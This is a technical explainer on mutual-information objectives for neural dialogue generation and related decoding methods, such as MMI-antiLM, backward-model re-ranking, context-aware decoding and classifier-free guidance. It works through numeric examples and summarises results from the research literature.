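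Rarity can dominate the ranking in real data too. In the word-association data, Woodrow and Piech found that ranking pairs by the overall frequency of the response alone correlated at 0.86 with the ranking by true PMI, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the sentence pairs, which have only three possible labels, the correlation was about zero. Open-ended conversation is more like word association, since the number of possible replies is enormous and their frequencies differ widely.

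*Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) objects that a hand-picked λ between 0 and 1 departs from true mutual information and makes the method ad hoc. The mathematical point is correct, but in the example this departure keeps the garbled string from scoring highest.

Li and colleagues got ungrammatical replies in practice, although they wrote that in theory any λ below 1 should be safe, because log p(T|S) always penalises an ungrammatical sentence more than the subtraction rewards it. This is true if the context doesn't change the probability of the garbled string. Its PMI is then zero and its score is (1 − λ) log p(T|S), which is very low unless λ is close to 1. But in the example, the question makes the string 100 times as likely, and it already scores highest at λ = 0.9.

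The backward form gives the same rankings. If the question has a probability of 0.001 among all contexts, then p(S|T) is 0.001 times the ratio for each reply.

| Reply | Probability of the question, given the reply | Backward form at λ = 0.5 | Backward form at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.00125 | −4.84 | −6.68 |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.04 | **−3.57** | −3.22 |
| Garbled string | 0.1 | −6.91 | **−2.30** |

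Apart from rounding, every score is 3.45 lower than before at λ = 0.5 and 6.91 lower at λ = 1. The differences come from the dropped term, λ log 0.001. The two forms are identical at λ = 0. The switches again occur at λ = 0.21 and λ = 0.89.

### Exact probabilities and separate models

The two forms agree because all the probabilities in the example come from one consistent set, but a real system estimates these probabilities with separate networks. The first form needs a forward model and a language model for replies, and the second needs a forward model and a backward model. Training does not ensure that the three networks' estimates satisfy Bayes' rule.

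*Dive into Deep Learning* makes a related point about single texts, which a model can in principle predict in any order, although some orders are harder to learn. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) studies the difference by training the same network with the same settings on normal and on reversed text. Exact probabilities would give a text the same total in both directions. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, though. According to *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), one earlier experiment left out the marker for the start of a text, so the forward total lacked the probability of the first token and the backward total lacked that of the last. (The backward model in dialogue swaps the context and the reply but still reads each of them in the normal order.)

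Errors matter most for rare strings, because the logarithm turns a tiny absolute error in probability into a large change in score. Suppose the language model gives the garbled string a prior of 0.00000001, a tenth of the correct value. The first form then ranks the string first once λ reaches 0.70, instead of 0.89. Suppose also that the backward model had nothing like the string in its training data and falls back on the question's overall frequency, 0.001. The second form then ranks the string last at every λ. At λ = 0.75, the first form therefore ranks the string first while the second ranks it last, even though both use the same forward model.

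Zhang and colleagues warn that a backward model may also be "bland" and tend to predict the same context for many different replies. Its score is then little help in choosing the reply that fits.

The prior probability of a reply is an average of p(T|S) over prompts, and it depends on which prompts are used. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) distinguishes an average over the prompts in a reference collection from an average over the prompts that the model itself would generate. PMI for real users requires the first, with a collection that represents what users ask. The paper's experiments replace the second with the probability that the model gives the reply after an empty prompt, which takes less computation.

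Woodrow and Piech asked a language model to state its probability estimates in words instead of taking them directly from the network. The prior probability was the main source of error in two of their three datasets. A model may estimate roughly how common PUSH is in English, but PMI depends on how often people write it in this experiment. Their best estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with true PMI.

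### Variety across contexts and within one context

Averaging PMI over all pairs gives an identity that separates two kinds of variety:

I(S; T) = H(T) − H(T|S)

H(T) is the entropy of the replies over all contexts together. H(T|S) is the entropy of the replies to a single context, averaged over contexts. Mutual information is high when different contexts get different replies and each context allows only a few.

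Four imaginary chatbots show how the terms combine. Each of them receives four different messages equally often, and the entropies are in bits.

| Behaviour | H(T) | H(T given S) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks one of four replies at random, whatever the message | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Has one fixed reply for each message | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Has two replies of its own for each message and picks one at random | 3 | 1 | 2 |

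The second chatbot uses as many different replies as the third, so the two could get the same distinct-n score, but the second chatbot's replies carry no information about the message. Zhang and colleagues give a realistic example of a system that is diverse but uninformative, one that varies between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you". Their example of an informative but not diverse system always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz". This fits their own definition only if the system gives that reply just to messages about music, since a reply given to every message would carry no information.

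The fourth chatbot has more variety than the third but the same mutual information, because the extra bit raises H(T) and H(T|S) equally. Having several good answers to one question therefore doesn't in itself raise mutual information, and it lowers it if the total variety, H(T), is fixed.

*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split to evaluate generated text and images, with a version of entropy that counts similar outputs as nearly the same. One image set showed many breeds of dogs and birds in response to similar prompts, and another showed the same dog and bird in the different scenes that the prompts specified. The second set scored higher on total variety, but the first scored higher on the part that corresponds to H(T|S), because its variety came from the model.

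Language models tend to lose some of H(T|S), the variety of replies to a given context. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, took the first three to five tokens of training texts and compared the next few tokens in the data with those that the models wrote. For OLMo, the training data had an effective number of 339 distinguishable continuations, against 297 with plain sampling and 219 with greedy decoding. Pythia and GPT-Neo showed the same pattern. Greedy decoding always continues the same opening in the same way, so strictly its H(T|S) is zero, but the measure gives a higher figure because it also treats similar openings as partly the same context. Maximising mutual information between context and reply wouldn't restore the lost variety, because mutual information is H(T) minus H(T|S).

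Variety within a context can also fall while variety across contexts rises. *ORPO* (2024), which introduces a method for training on human preferences, measured the similarity of eight replies to the same instruction and of replies to different instructions. Compared with DPO, another preference method, ORPO made the replies of Phi-2, a small model, less varied within an instruction but more varied across instructions. The paper infers that Phi-2's replies had become more specific to the instruction. Similarity scores aren't entropies, but this pattern is consistent with higher mutual information.

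A system can get varied replies to the same context by using mutual information between the reply and something other than the context. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the model a prompt and a label z, one of N "skills", and rewards it when its reply is more likely under that label than on average over all N labels, so different labels have to lead to different replies. The quantity is I(T; z|S) = H(T|S) − H(T|S, z), in which H(T|S) has a plus sign.

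### Relevance or diversity

In their 2015 paper, Li and colleagues called their objective "diversity-promoting". Khayrallah and Sedoc dispute that label in their work on Grice's maxims. They argue that MMI-bidi addresses relevance, since it scores how predictable the context is from the reply, and that this isn't diversity "broadly speaking". Zhang and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the 2015 paper, say more mildly that the paper conflated informative replies with diverse ones.

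The identity supports Khayrallah and Sedoc on variety within a context, which the score doesn't reward. They are only partly right about variety across contexts. If a system always gives the same reply to the same context, its H(T|S) is zero, so its mutual information equals H(T). Such a system's replies can identify their contexts only if they differ between contexts.

The connection doesn't work equally well in the other direction. A chatbot that answered each message with its own serial number would have the highest possible H(T), and its replies would identify the messages perfectly. But a backward model trained on human conversations couldn't decode the numbers and would score them badly. Zhang and colleagues use an inequality that covers this case:

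I(S; T) ≥ H(S) + average of log q(S|T)

where q is the backward model and the average is over the system's own replies. H(S) depends only on what users write. A high backward score therefore guarantees high mutual information, but high mutual information doesn't guarantee a high backward score. So the backward score rewards relevance of the kind found in human conversation, and variety across contexts follows from it.

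This guarantee applies to the pure backward score, at λ = 1, but the weights used in practice can be much lower. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *SMRT Chatbots*, re-ranked lists of 100 candidates with a backward model. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept 0.1, which did best on automatic measures of quality. Even at that weight, those measures were slightly lower with re-ranking than without it, and distinct-2 fell from 11.6% to 10.1%, whereas Li and colleagues had seen diversity rise. A weight of 0.1 leaves nine tenths of the score to likelihood, and in the three-reply example it would leave "I don't know" in first place. The low weight could explain why diversity didn't improve, but not why it fell. The result shows that adding a backward term doesn't by itself make a system's output more varied.

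### Truth, politeness and usefulness

The score contains only probabilities, so it can't be used to distinguish a true reply from a false one that is equally typical of the context. In the age example, "Twenty-five" scores the same whether the speaker is 25 or 60. Khayrallah and Sedoc illustrate Grice's maxim of truthfulness with the question "What color is grass?" and the reply "Grass is purple." This false reply makes the question easy to guess, so a backward model would probably score it well above "I don't know."

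Mutual information doesn't measure politeness or usefulness either. An insult about someone's age can identify the question as clearly as a polite answer does. "You are asking how old I am" identifies the question almost perfectly but doesn't answer it. The forward term penalizes such replies only to the extent that they are rare in the training conversations, and its weight shrinks as λ rises.

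## Subtracting the reply's general probability during decoding

MMI-antiLM penalizes common replies while the system is still writing, so a reply that starts like "I don't know" can drop out of the search before it is complete. This works because log p(T|S) − λ log p(T) splits into one term per word. A backward model can't be used this way because it needs the finished reply.

### The search, word by word

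Li and colleagues run two networks side by side. The forward model predicts the next word from the context and the reply so far, and a language model predicts it from the reply so far alone. Each possible next word t_k gets the score

log p(t_k|S, t₁, …, t_{k−1}) − λ log p(t_k|t₁, …, t_{k−1})

Suppose that "I" begins 30% of replies to "How old are you?" and 25% of all replies, while "Twenty-five" begins 2% of replies to that question and 0.05% of all replies. By likelihood alone, "I" ranks far higher. At λ = 0.5, "I" scores −0.51 and "Twenty-five" scores −0.11, so "Twenty-five" ranks higher from the first word.

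The rest of decoding is ordinary beam search, with the sum of these scores in place of the log-likelihood. The beam size is 200, and the system tries 200 possible next words for each unfinished reply, so every step produces 40,000 candidates. Replies can have up to 20 words. Each finished reply gets a bonus for its length, and the system outputs the one with the highest total.

Every additional word lowers log p(T|S), so without the length bonus short replies would have an advantage. The bonus makes no difference during the search, because all unfinished replies have the same length at any given step. Li and colleagues automatically tuned λ and the size of the bonus for the best BLEU on a separate set of conversations, but they don't report the values.

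### Ungrammatical replies

A language model gives a high probability to fluent text as well as to common text, so subtracting its score also penalises fluency. Suppose the reply so far is "I'm twenty-five years" and λ is 0.5. The forward model and the language model both give "old" a probability of 0.9, so its score is −0.05. The forward model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.001 and the language model gives it 0.0000005, so its score is 0.35, and the search prefers "I'm twenty-five years Tuesday". The preceding words already predict "old", so the context adds nothing to its probability, whereas "Tuesday" scores higher because its probability under the forward model, though tiny, is 2,000 times its probability under the language model.

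Li and colleagues' solution is to penalise only the first few words, for two reasons. One has to do with variety. Their network mixes each new word into its summary of the conversation, so the influence of the context fades as the reply grows, and the first words largely determine the rest. A penalty on those words therefore does the most to make replies differ. The other reason is grammar. As the context fades, the language model's influence comes to dominate, and they saw ungrammatical passages mostly in the later parts of replies, especially long ones. (Many later networks have an attention mechanism that looks back at the whole context for every word, which should make the fading weaker.)

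Their printed formula for this restriction can't be right. It multiplies each word's probability by a weight that is 1 for the early words and 0 for the later ones, and then multiplies all the results together. A single zero makes the whole product zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and subtracting it would give every reply longer than the threshold an infinitely good score. The workable version adds up the log-probabilities of the first c words only:

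score(T) = log p(T|S) − λ · [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂|t₁) + … + log p(t_c|t₁, …, t_{c−1})] + μN

N is the length of the reply and μ is the weight of the length bonus. The paper calls both c and μ "γ", and its final formula leaves out the logarithms. With c = 3, the penalty does not apply to the fourth word in the example, so "old" scores −0.11 and "Tuesday" −6.91. Li and colleagues also tried a penalty that fades gradually, which did no better than a sharp cut-off.

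A later translation experiment also supports a penalty that acts mainly on the early words. In *Anti-LM Decoding for Zero-shot In-context Machine Translation*, Sia, DeLucia and Duh (2023) asked language models to translate without examples. The models often produced nothing or carried on in the source language. Sia and colleagues therefore subtracted the model's score for continuing the source sentence, with a weight that shrinks by 70% at each word. With beam search, this raised the BLEU of XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, from 3.7 to 27.0 for English to Portuguese. Most of the gains came from sentences the models would otherwise have failed to translate. Among the successful translations, about as many got worse as got better.

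They also tried subtracting a score that depends only on the instruction, once with a constant weight and once with a shrinking one. For Llama 7B translating English to French, beam search scored 38.1 with no penalty, 35.4 with the constant one and 38.6 with the shrinking one. With greedy decoding, all three were within a point of each other. The two penalties started at different strengths, and the shrinking one reused its score from the first word for every later word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking the weight.

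*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) subtracts a word's log-probability under a weaker model from its log-probability under a stronger one. To protect against garbled text, it first removes every word whose probability under the stronger model is too low. This kind of filter would rule out "Tuesday" in the example, however rare the word is in general.

### Results on film dialogue

Li and colleagues trained their models on the OpenSubtitles collection, which they estimated at 60 to 70 million lines. Because subtitles don't show who is speaking, they drew their tuning and test pairs from the Internet Movie Script Database, whose scripts name the speaker of every line. Each set had 2,000 pairs, with messages and replies of 6 to 18 words, and they computed BLEU against one human reply per message.

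| | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| MMI-antiLM | 1.74 (+36%) | 0.0184 (+229%) | 0.0660 (+385%) |
| MMI-bidi | 1.44 (+12.5%) | 0.0103 (+84%) | 0.0303 (+123%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the scores. Two percentages printed in the paper, the 28.2% BLEU gain for MMI-bidi and the 407% distinct-2 gain for MMI-antiLM, do not match those scores.

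On film dialogue, MMI-antiLM did better than MMI-bidi because it changes which replies the search finds. MMI-bidi can only reorder a list of replies already generated using likelihood, and Li and colleagues report that these lists stayed "conservative and uninteresting". On Twitter, where the ordinary model was less repetitive, MMI-bidi did better.

The BLEU gains are harder to interpret than the gains in variety. References must be at least six words long, which excludes "I don't know." even if the full stop counts as a word, so the test disadvantages a system that keeps giving that reply. BLEU also penalises short replies, and Li and colleagues describe the length bonus only for the two mutual-information systems. Some of the BLEU gain may therefore come from longer replies, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the subtraction.

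Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), describes the same experiment but gives different scores, with MMI-bidi now ahead of MMI-antiLM. BLEU is 7.16 for likelihood, 7.60 for MMI-antiLM and 8.26 for MMI-bidi, and distinct-2 is 0.133, 0.220 and 0.288 respectively. Li doesn't explain the change, but the dissertation adds a modified beam search that makes candidate lists more varied by penalising the lower-ranked continuations of each partial reply. If he used it for these scores, the reversal would fit the explanation that dull candidate lists had held MMI-bidi back, but he doesn't say whether he did. Mutual information improves on likelihood in both versions, but it remains unclear which form is better on film dialogue.

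MMI-antiLM's randomly chosen sample replies are more varied than the baseline's, but not always more relevant. To "How come you never say it?" the baseline answered "I don't know", and MMI-antiLM answered "Because I don't want to hurt you". But MMI-antiLM answered "I'm losing my grip." with "I'm the only one in the world." and "This has nothing to do with him." with "I know him as much." Li and colleagues had people rate only MMI-bidi, on the Twitter data, so they don't report how often MMI-antiLM still wrote ungrammatical replies after the fix.

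### The same subtraction in later systems

Researchers later used the subtraction against a different fault, text that ignores or contradicts its source. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) applies it to summarisation models, which sometimes add facts that aren't in the article. Here S is a news article and T is a one-sentence summary. Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that an uncertain model defaults to words that are common in general, much as a dialogue model defaults to "I don't know". In summaries with hand-labelled errors, the model was indeed more uncertain on average at the first word of an invented passage than at words the article supports.

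They therefore subtract only when the model is uncertain. The score of the next word is

log p(t_k|S, t₁, …, t_{k−1}) − λ log p(t_k|t₁, …, t_{k−1}) if H ≥ τ, and log p(t_k|S, t₁, …, t_{k−1}) otherwise

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next word and τ is a threshold. Subtracting at every word lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary, by 3.13%. Subtracting only at uncertain words lowered it by 0.977%.

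The evidence that the summaries became more accurate is weak. For the smaller of two models, one automatic measure of factual accuracy rose from 0.155 to 0.167, while another fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the measure that rose because its developers had trained it on the same kind of summaries, but they had no human ratings. In their example, the smaller model's new summary describes a driver killing "a couple", although the article reports the death of one motorcyclist. The larger model's new summary correctly adds that the driver had been drinking.

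With large language models, the subtraction no longer needs a second network. The same model can supply both probabilities if it runs once with the full prompt and once with part of the prompt removed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use this for questions about a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. LLaMA, for example, still answered that Argentina had won two World Cups after reading a passage that listed three. Their context-aware decoding scores each next word by

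(1 + α) log p(word | passage, question, answer so far) − α log p(word | question, answer so far)

Dividing the score by 1 + α doesn't change which word scores highest, and gives the MMI-antiLM score with λ = α/(1 + α). Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 (λ ≈ 0.33) for summaries and α = 1 (λ = 0.5) for conflicting passages. The subtracted term is still conditioned on the question, so it penalizes answers that are likely for this question without the passage, rather than answers that are common everywhere.

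One of their tests, NQ-Swap, takes questions with a supporting passage and replaces the right answer in the passage with another name, which the model should then give. LLaMA with 30 billion parameters gave the new name for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. On the original passages, context-aware decoding lowered the largest FLAN-T5 model's score from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having seen these questions in training.

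Classifier-free guidance arrives at the same formula from image generation, where it makes pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply it to text:

log p(word | answer so far) + γ · [log p(word | prompt, answer so far) − log p(word | answer so far)]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary decoding. A larger γ is equivalent to setting α = γ − 1 in the previous formula, except that the subtracted run now omits the whole prompt. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA 7B correctly completed 81.3% of the passages in LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, up from 73.6% with ordinary decoding. But its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56.0% to 52.7%. The second run nearly doubles the computation. On five of nine tasks, adding guidance did not perform significantly differently from using a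 model twice the size.

Sanchez and colleagues also had people compare replies from a chatbot, GPT4All, told to answer in a particular style. Here the subtracted run kept the user's question but replaced the style instruction with the default instruction. At γ = 3, people judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed just as relevant to the question. Relevance fell at γ = 4 and above.

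Guidance also reduced variety within a context. With one attempt per problem, a small model solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems without guidance and 11.8% at γ = 1.1. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 22.0% without guidance but only 20.1% at γ = 1.1 and 17.6% at γ = 2. With guidance, it never solved some hard problems that it had occasionally solved before. This is consistent with the mathematics, since mutual information does not reward different replies to the same context.

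### Answers the model already knows

The subtraction can also spoil correct answers. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested context-aware decoding on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. The average score rose from 60.3 to 68.1 when the passage contradicted the model's memory, but fell from 74.7 to 72.6 when the two agreed. Doubling the subtraction's strength increased that loss to 7.7 points.

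One test question asks who plays Zoey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage contains "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding. Suppose the model gives "Rashida Jones" a probability of 0.9 with the passage and 0.8 without it, and gives "Zooey Rice" 0.05 and 0.0001. At α = 1, "Rashida Jones" scores 0.01 and "Zooey Rice" scores 3.22. The right answer was already likely without the passage, so the passage could hardly raise its probability, while the wrong answer became much more likely because it appears in the text. PMI limits the scores of common replies in conversation in the same way.

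Lee and colleagues reduce the damage by making two smaller subtractions. The first uses a prompt with an unrelated passage in place of the real one, and the second keeps the real passage but uses an instruction to ignore it. The second matters mainly when the model's memory and the passage disagree, so it can have a larger weight (1.0, against 0.5 for the first) without doing much harm elsewhere. This version gained 7.2 points on passages that contradict the model's memory and 0.8 on passages that agree with it. It takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

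In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) found larger losses. They gave models questions, each with a short text that either restated the right answer or contained a plausible wrong one, such as a nearby year. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

| | Text restates the answer | Text contains a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 58.4 | 60.4 |
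| With the text, ordinary decoding | 77.6 | 36.2 |
| With the text, context-aware decoding | 60.4 | 11.4 |
| With the text, Tao and Agrawal's method | 84.4 | 66.0 |

Their method chooses between the two runs at each word. If the predictions with and without the text are similar and the run without the text is confident, the method uses the word from that run. Otherwise it uses the word from the run with the text, if that run is confident. It uses a form of subtraction only when neither condition holds, which happened for 1% to 2% of words. In a smaller test, leaving out the subtraction changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Tao and Agrawal set the confidence thresholds using this model and questions of this kind, so the figures in the last row probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. With the same thresholds, two other models also did better with this method than with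 context-aware decoding, but the improvement on the near misses was smaller.

The benefit on passages that contradict a model's knowledge also looks smaller than it did in 2023. On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding raised the average score from 56.9 to 62.4 in Lee and colleagues' test, but it lowered the scores of all three models in Tao and Agrawal's test, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. The scoring rules differ between these studies, but newer models already follow a passage much more often, which leaves less to correct. Prompt wording may explain part of the difference between the two tests. Tao and Agrawal's prompt already told the models to use only the text provided. Lee and colleagues gained 3.4 points on NQ-Swap with ordinary sampling by telling the models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge.

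## Re-ranking candidates with a backward model

MMI-bidi uses a forward model and ordinary beam search to generate a list of complete replies, then re-ranks them with a backward model, which scores each reply by how probable the context is given that reply. The candidates are usually grammatical because they all have high probability under the forward model, so the method mostly avoids the garbled text that subtracting a language model's score can cause. However, it can't select a reply that the beam search didn't find.

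### The procedure

Li and colleagues built the backward model by training a second network on the same conversations with contexts and replies swapped. It had the same design as the forward model, with four layers to read the reply and four to predict the context. The system outputs the candidate with the highest

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) + μN

where μN is the same length bonus as before. Li and colleagues again tuned both weights for BLEU, and they note that this tends to weight the two models about equally.

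Beam search can't use this score directly because it has to compare unfinished replies, and the backward score depends on words that the system hasn't written yet. The opening "I'm" might become "I'm twenty-five", which makes a question about age easy to guess, or "I'm not sure", which doesn't. Finding the best ending for every opening would mean trying every possible ending. Even scoring the unfinished replies would take a lot of computation. With a beam of 200, each step produces 40,000 extended replies, and each would need its own run of the backward model, whereas a finished list needs only one run per candidate.

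### Results on Twitter

The main test used 23 million Twitter exchanges from the summer of 2012, with the message and the turn before it as the context. The test set had 2,114 conversations, most with several reference replies. The last two systems in the table are the older phrase-based ones, trained on about 50 million exchanges.

| | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
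| Likelihood, greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Phrase-based translation, re-ranked by neural models | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

MMI-bidi raised distinct-2 by 0.163 over the baseline. Greedy decoding achieved a quarter of that gain by searching less thoroughly, without a second model.

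The size of the BLEU gain is uncertain because the paper's table gives 5.22 for MMI-bidi, while its text gives 5.90 for the same beam size. The text also gives 5.86 for a beam of 50 and 5.76 for a beam of 20. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The improvement over the baseline is 21% if the score is 5.22 and 37% if it is 5.90. The test set also favoured the method somewhat, because the researchers who assembled it chose replies partly for being relevant and interesting, and a dull reply is unlikely to match those.

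In the randomly chosen samples, MMI-bidi's replies are more specific but not always better answers. When someone asked how long it takes to learn a drill, the baseline replied "I don't even know." and MMI-bidi replied "Like 2 weeks ago!!", which is about time but doesn't answer the question. Both systems answered "I am off all week next week" with "What time you going?"

Li and colleagues also had people compare MMI-bidi's replies with those of four other systems on 1,000 test items, with five judges for each pair. The gain is the average difference between the two systems' scores.

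| MMI-bidi compared with | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Likelihood, greedy decoding | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Phrase-based translation | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Phrase-based translation, re-ranked | 0.28 | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The paper doesn't define the scoring exactly. If a preferred reply scores 1 and the other 0, a gain of 0.11 means judges chose MMI-bidi 11 percentage points more often than the baseline, for example 45% to 34%, with the rest tied. The phrase-based systems had the most varied output and lost by the widest margins, so a high distinct-2 doesn't mean a system's replies are good.

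The judges were told to prefer replies more specific to the conversation over generic ones. The comparison therefore confirms that MMI-bidi's replies are more specific, but it is weaker evidence that people would prefer them by their own criteria. On other days, judges without this instruction rated the overall quality of MMI-bidi's replies at 3.84 out of 5 on average. They rated no other system this way, so the figure doesn't show an improvement.

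### Lists of near-identical replies

If the candidate replies to "What is your name?" are only "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir.", the backward model can only re-rank those three. Li and colleagues gave this lack of variety as the reason MMI-bidi gained less than MMI-antiLM on film dialogue. Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse*, calls the assumption that beam search produces varied candidates "far from valid", because they often differ only in punctuation or the form of a word.

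Some candidate lists contain much better replies than the most likely one. *Beam Search with Bidirectional Strategies for Neural Response Generation* (2021) compares the most likely reply with the reply in the beam that has the highest BLEU score against the human reply. With a beam of 50, the most likely replies scored 2.52 on one dataset and the best ones 5.77, while on the other dataset the scores were 1.30 and 2.56. A real re-ranker can't reach the higher scores because it has no access to the human reply, and the best of 50 candidates will share some words with that reply by luck.

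*A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) tested whether re-ranking works better with a more varied list of candidates. Its beam search ranks the possible next words after each unfinished reply and subtracts γ times the rank from each candidate's score. Suppose the beam has room for two replies, and "he is" and "he has" both score slightly higher than "it is". Ordinary beam search keeps the two that start with "he". With the penalty, "he has" loses 2γ because it ranks second among the continuations of "he". "It is" loses only γ because it ranks first among the continuations of "it", so it can take second place in the beam.

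The system was trained on film subtitles, and the candidate replies from a beam search of width 10 were re-ranked by forward probability, backward probability, length and language-model probability. The table shows BLEU scores on three test sets, grouped by the length of the human reply.

| | All lengths | Up to 6 words | Over 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam, no re-ranking | 1.30 | 1.59 | 0.89 |
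| Varied beam, no re-ranking | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| Ordinary beam, re-ranked | 1.88 | 2.52 | 1.17 |
| Varied beam, re-ranked | 2.21 | 2.75 | 1.68 |

With the ordinary beam, re-ranking improved BLEU by 58% when the human reply was short but only 31% when it was long. With the varied beam, it improved BLEU by 69% for short replies and 58% for long ones. This fits the explanation well, since the candidate lists for long replies were the most repetitive. In one example, most of the ordinary beam's candidates told the other speaker to go somewhere to fight, and differed mainly in whether the place was a temple, a police station or a palace.

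### Scoring unfinished replies

Another way around the poor lists is to estimate the backward score while the system is still writing the reply. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, tried two estimators. One is a small network that uses the forward model's internal state after each word to predict log p(S|T) for the finished reply. The other is a set of backward models trained on incomplete replies. For the question "what's your name" and the reply "my name is john", these models learn to predict the question from "my", from "my name" and so on. This makes the training set about ten times larger, so the researchers trained a separate model for each length of incomplete reply. The second method generally worked better but needed many machines.

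| | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.45 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Re-ranking finished replies | 1.72 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Estimating the backward score during the search | 1.87 | 0.019 | 0.058 |

The early estimate helped mainly with longer replies. Its BLEU was 2.13 against 2.10 for re-ranking where the human reply had fewer than eight words, and 1.52 against 1.34 where it had more. (The paper also gives likelihood a score of 1.58 on both of these subsets, which would put it above either method on long replies. This is hard to square with its 1.45 on the full set, so one of the figures may be a misprint.)

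In one sample, the system answered "what is up with those two?" with "i don't know what's going on" when it chose replies by likelihood. Re-ranking selected a longer version of the same reply, with a mild oath, because nothing more interesting was left on the list. With the early estimate, the system suggested going back to have a look. With five times the weight on the backward score, it answered a remark about an eight-symbol address with "it's a very old house in paris". Searching for replies with a high backward score finds more specific ones, but it also increases the chance of finding irrelevant ones.

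### Sampled candidates

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, replaced the beam-search list with samples. They trained a 345-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges. For each context, the model samples 16 replies, choosing each word from the ten most probable. A backward model of the same size then scores the replies, and the system outputs the one with the highest p(S|T), with no forward term or length bonus in the score.

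The table gives results on 6,000 Reddit contexts, each with several human references. BLEU-4 counts phrases of up to four words that match the references. METEOR also measures overlap, but it accepts related word forms and gives more weight to how much of the reference the reply covers.

| | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Distinct-2 | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without re-ranking | 4.56% | 9.81% | 26.3% | 12.19 |
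| Beam search, beam of 10 | 7.92% | 10.74% | 48.74% | 11.34 |
| 16 samples, re-ranked | 3.94% | 11.23% | 45.55% | 17.21 |
| Human replies | 7.48% | 10.64% | 63.0% | 13.10 |

Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe the first row as greedy decoding, so the comparison combines the effects of sampling and re-ranking. Sampling alone would probably have raised distinct-2, but the paper doesn't include a result for a single random sample, which would separate the two effects.

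Re-ranking also favors longer replies, because they give the backward model more clues to the context and nothing in the score counteracts this. The chosen replies were 41% longer than those without re-ranking, and longer than the human ones. Extra words make it easier to cover a reference but reduce the share of the reply that matches it, which may partly explain why METEOR rose and BLEU-4 fell.

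The human evaluation results are stronger than those from 2015 because the judges answered separate questions about relevance, informativeness and similarity to a human reply. Three judges compared each pair of replies for 2,000 contexts.

| | Re-ranked or not re-ranked | Re-ranked or human |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 52% to 40% | 48% to 43% |
| More informative | 54% to 41% | 50% to 46% |
| More likely to be human | 54% to 41% | 50% to 46% |

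The remaining judgements were neutral. Without re-ranking, the model did slightly worse than the human replies on all three questions, so re-ranking was enough to put it ahead. More than doubling the model's size to 762 million parameters barely changed the judges' preferences.

The judges preferred the re-ranked replies to human ones partly because the human replies came from Reddit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found many of these erratic or dependent on jokes that the judges didn't know. One judge protested that "I was today years old when I realized this" didn't sound human. The result therefore doesn't mean that the system converses better than a person, and the judges rated only single replies.

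The automatic measures favored beam search, which had the highest BLEU-4 and distinct-2 of the three methods, but judges found its replies less relevant than those of the plain model, by 40% to 50%. The judges didn't compare beam search with re-ranking directly.

It may seem surprising that the backward score could work on its own, since pure mutual information can favour rare and garbled replies. The forward model still has an influence, though, because it supplies the samples. In the earlier example, the garbled string has the best backward score of the three replies to "How old are you?", but the forward model gives it a probability of only 0.00001. It would appear among 16 samples about once in 6,000 attempts. (This protection weakens as the number of samples grows. Using the backward score as a training reward removes it, and DialoGPT then learned to repeat the context.)

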